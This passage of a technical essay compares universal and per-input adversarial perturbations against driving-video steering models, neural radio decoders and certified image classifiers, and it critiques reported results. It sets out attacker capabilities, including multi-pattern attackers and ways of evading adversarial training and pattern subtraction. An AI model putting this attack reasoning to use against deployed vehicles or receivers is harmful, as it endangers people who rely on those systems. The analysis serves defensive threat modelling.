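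| Model | Videos | Steering error | Speed error | Frames with steering error above 3.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | simulated | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h | 96.3% |
| CILR | simulated | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h | 90.5% |
| MotionTransformer | real | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h | 33.5% |

But the search fitted each pattern to a video of 15 to 66 frames, and the pattern was scored on those same frames, so none of the inputs were unseen. This is the group attacker described earlier, where the group is every frame in the video. The results therefore don't show how well the attack would work if the attacker had to prepare the pattern before the drive.

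The difference between the models is also hard to interpret. MotionTransformer takes a second input, optical flow, which records movement between frames, and the attack left this input unchanged. In a car that calculates optical flow from the camera's images, a fixed pattern on the lens would affect both inputs.

A larger uncertainty is that the videos were recordings, so a wrong steering angle had no effect on the next frame. In a moving car it would change the view, and the errors could then build up or the model could correct them. *AD²* (2026) tested complete driving systems in such a closed loop and says this kind of test has received very little attention. Its attackers lack the weights, so its results concern a weaker attacker than the one in the specification.

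### Radio receivers

The first premise is strongest for radio. A transmitter encodes a message as a longer series of values, each +1 or −1, with enough redundancy to correct errors. The receiver picks up

y = s + z

where s is the transmitted series and z is random noise. A decoder then tries to recover s. Some recent decoders are neural networks, and *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* tests how well they cope with a small extra signal δ.

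A per-input attacker would have to choose the perturbation δ after seeing the received signal y. A transmitter elsewhere can't do that, however fast its computer, because the noise isn't known until the signal arrives. A universal attacker chooses one δ for all messages and all noise, and can practise on unlimited samples by simulating both.

These are failure rates for CrossMPT, one of the neural decoders, on a code with 49 values at the lowest noise level tested:

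| Extra signal | Messages decoded wrongly |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 50,000 |
| Random | 1 in 9,800 |
| Universal, by gradient ascent | 1 in 640 |
| Universal, from the main direction of the gradients | 1 in 340 |
| Per-input, one step | 1 in 170 |
| Per-input, 20 steps | 1 in 26 |

The order matches the theory, and a single gradient step for each input did more damage here than either universal method. A defender who judged the decoder by the last row would be preparing for an attacker who can alter the signal inside the receiver.

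The sizes of the effects are less believable. The stated limit on δ is 0.1% of the received signal's Euclidean norm. For a fixed δ and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a standard bound says that a failure rate of p can rise to at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖₂/σ )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With the paper's noise level, a failure rate of 1 in 50,000 could rise only to about 1 in 47,000. If the limit was instead 0.1% of the signal's energy, as the text also says, the ceiling is about 1 in 6,700. The reported 1 in 640 is far above both, so the extra signals must have been larger than stated or the test must have differed from its description. The paper's two main tables also disagree about another decoder, ECCT, giving 1 in 200 and 1 in 800 for what seems to be the same universal attack.

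The second premise also needs care here because the experiments add δ exactly at the receiver. A distant transmitter would have to align its signal with the start of each coded message, and the radio channel would distort the signal on the way. The paper presents the fixed shift mainly as a model of persistent interference or faulty hardware, neither of which requires an attacker.

None of the four cases meets every part of the specification exactly:

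| Case | Weights known | Every value free | Small norm | Inputs unseen | Samples available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera sticker | yes | no, only dot positions and colours | no formal limit | yes, but their class is known | photographs of the same class, from other cameras |
| Transformed patterns | yes | yes, before the transformation | Euclidean limit | yes | yes, 2,000 images |
| Driving videos | yes | yes | l-infinity limit | no | the attacked frames themselves |
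| Radio decoder | yes | yes, at the receiver | Euclidean limit, relative to the signal | yes | yes, by simulation |

All four attackers know the model's weights. This is the easiest assumption to make in a laboratory, but for a particular car or receiver it may be harder to justify than any other.

### Cheaper protection and false security

The third premise has the best support. Xu and Singh trained a CIFAR-10 network against their robust patterns and got 90.1% clean accuracy in 12 minutes, compared with 83.5% in 48 minutes for ordinary adversarial training. Under attack, the shares of successful copies were 0.4% and 0.2%, respectively. They call the study preliminary, and its strict measure of success could miss much of the damage. But the findings are consistent with the results of Shafahi and colleagues and with the higher clean accuracy of CITRUS.

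The saving isn't always large, however, and in the ImageNet tests of shared training it vanished at about 75% accuracy.

In the CITRUS paper, Xu and Singh warn that the universal threat model could give practitioners "a false sense of security" where per-input attacks are feasible. A certificate for one shared pattern doesn't protect against an attacker who can tailor the pattern to each image. A buyer who reads only "certified robust" might not notice this limit.

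The threat model should follow from the deployment. A sealed roadside camera and an upload form can run the same classifier but need different defences. For the camera, the developer can ask who could touch the lens and who could reach the cable behind it. Any user of the upload form could be a per-input attacker, who tailors the perturbation to each image.

In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, universal training gave about 6 points higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, but about 29 points lower accuracy under per-image attack. By a rough calculation, the universally trained network makes fewer mistakes overall if less than about 18% of inputs carry a per-image attack and the rest are clean. If a mistake under attack does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold for less total harm is about 1%. Attackers choose their methods, so if per-image attacks are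 possible, the defender can't assume that they will stay rare.

The reply is sound, but it requires the developer to keep checking how the network is used. A network trained for a camera may later be used on uploaded images, and the new user won't be able to tell from its weights that it was trained for a camera.

### Attackers with several patterns

The specification leaves out attackers who can do more than impose one pattern and less than tailor a new one to each input. Consider an attacker who prepares K patterns and picks one after seeing the input. The corresponding risk is

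ρ_K = max over v₁, …, v_K in S of E[ max over k of L(x + v_k, y) ]

With K = 1 this is the universal risk. It can't fall as K grows, and it never exceeds the adversarial risk.

An attacker with two patterns can cause far more errors than an attacker with one. In the earlier example of four numbers on a line, a single shift causes errors on at most 50% of inputs. An attacker who can choose between shifting up by 4 and shifting down by 4 can cause an error every time, and needs to know only whether the input is positive or negative. This attacker computes nothing new when the input arrives, so the first premise doesn't rule them out, and a certificate for a single shared pattern doesn't cover them.

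Even an attacker with one pattern gains from being able to switch it on and off, because a pattern that makes a car steer right is most dangerous at particular moments. An average over all frames does not show this.

Using several patterns also helps an attacker who can't see the inputs, if the defender is trying to learn the pattern. Suppose a pixel's value has a standard deviation of 60 across unrelated images. The average of 900 such images has a standard deviation of only about 2, so a defender who knows the normal average can detect a fixed shift of 10 and subtract it. Xu and Singh describe work by Bahramali and colleagues on wireless systems, where adversarial training and subtraction both worked well against a single universal pattern, but an attacker with a generator that produced many different patterns could get around both defences. Many different patterns are easy to find for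 image networks too, as the shuffling experiment on GoogLeNet showed.

An attacker may also be able to update the pattern, but only slowly. If a new pattern takes two seconds to compute and a camera records 30 frames a second, each pattern has to work for the next 60 frames. The attacker has seen the most recent frames, which usually look much like the next ones, so this attacker could do better than one who prepared the pattern a week earlier. The videos in *UniAda* are about the right length to measure this advantage, but the experimenter would have to fit the pattern to one stretch of driving and test it on the next.
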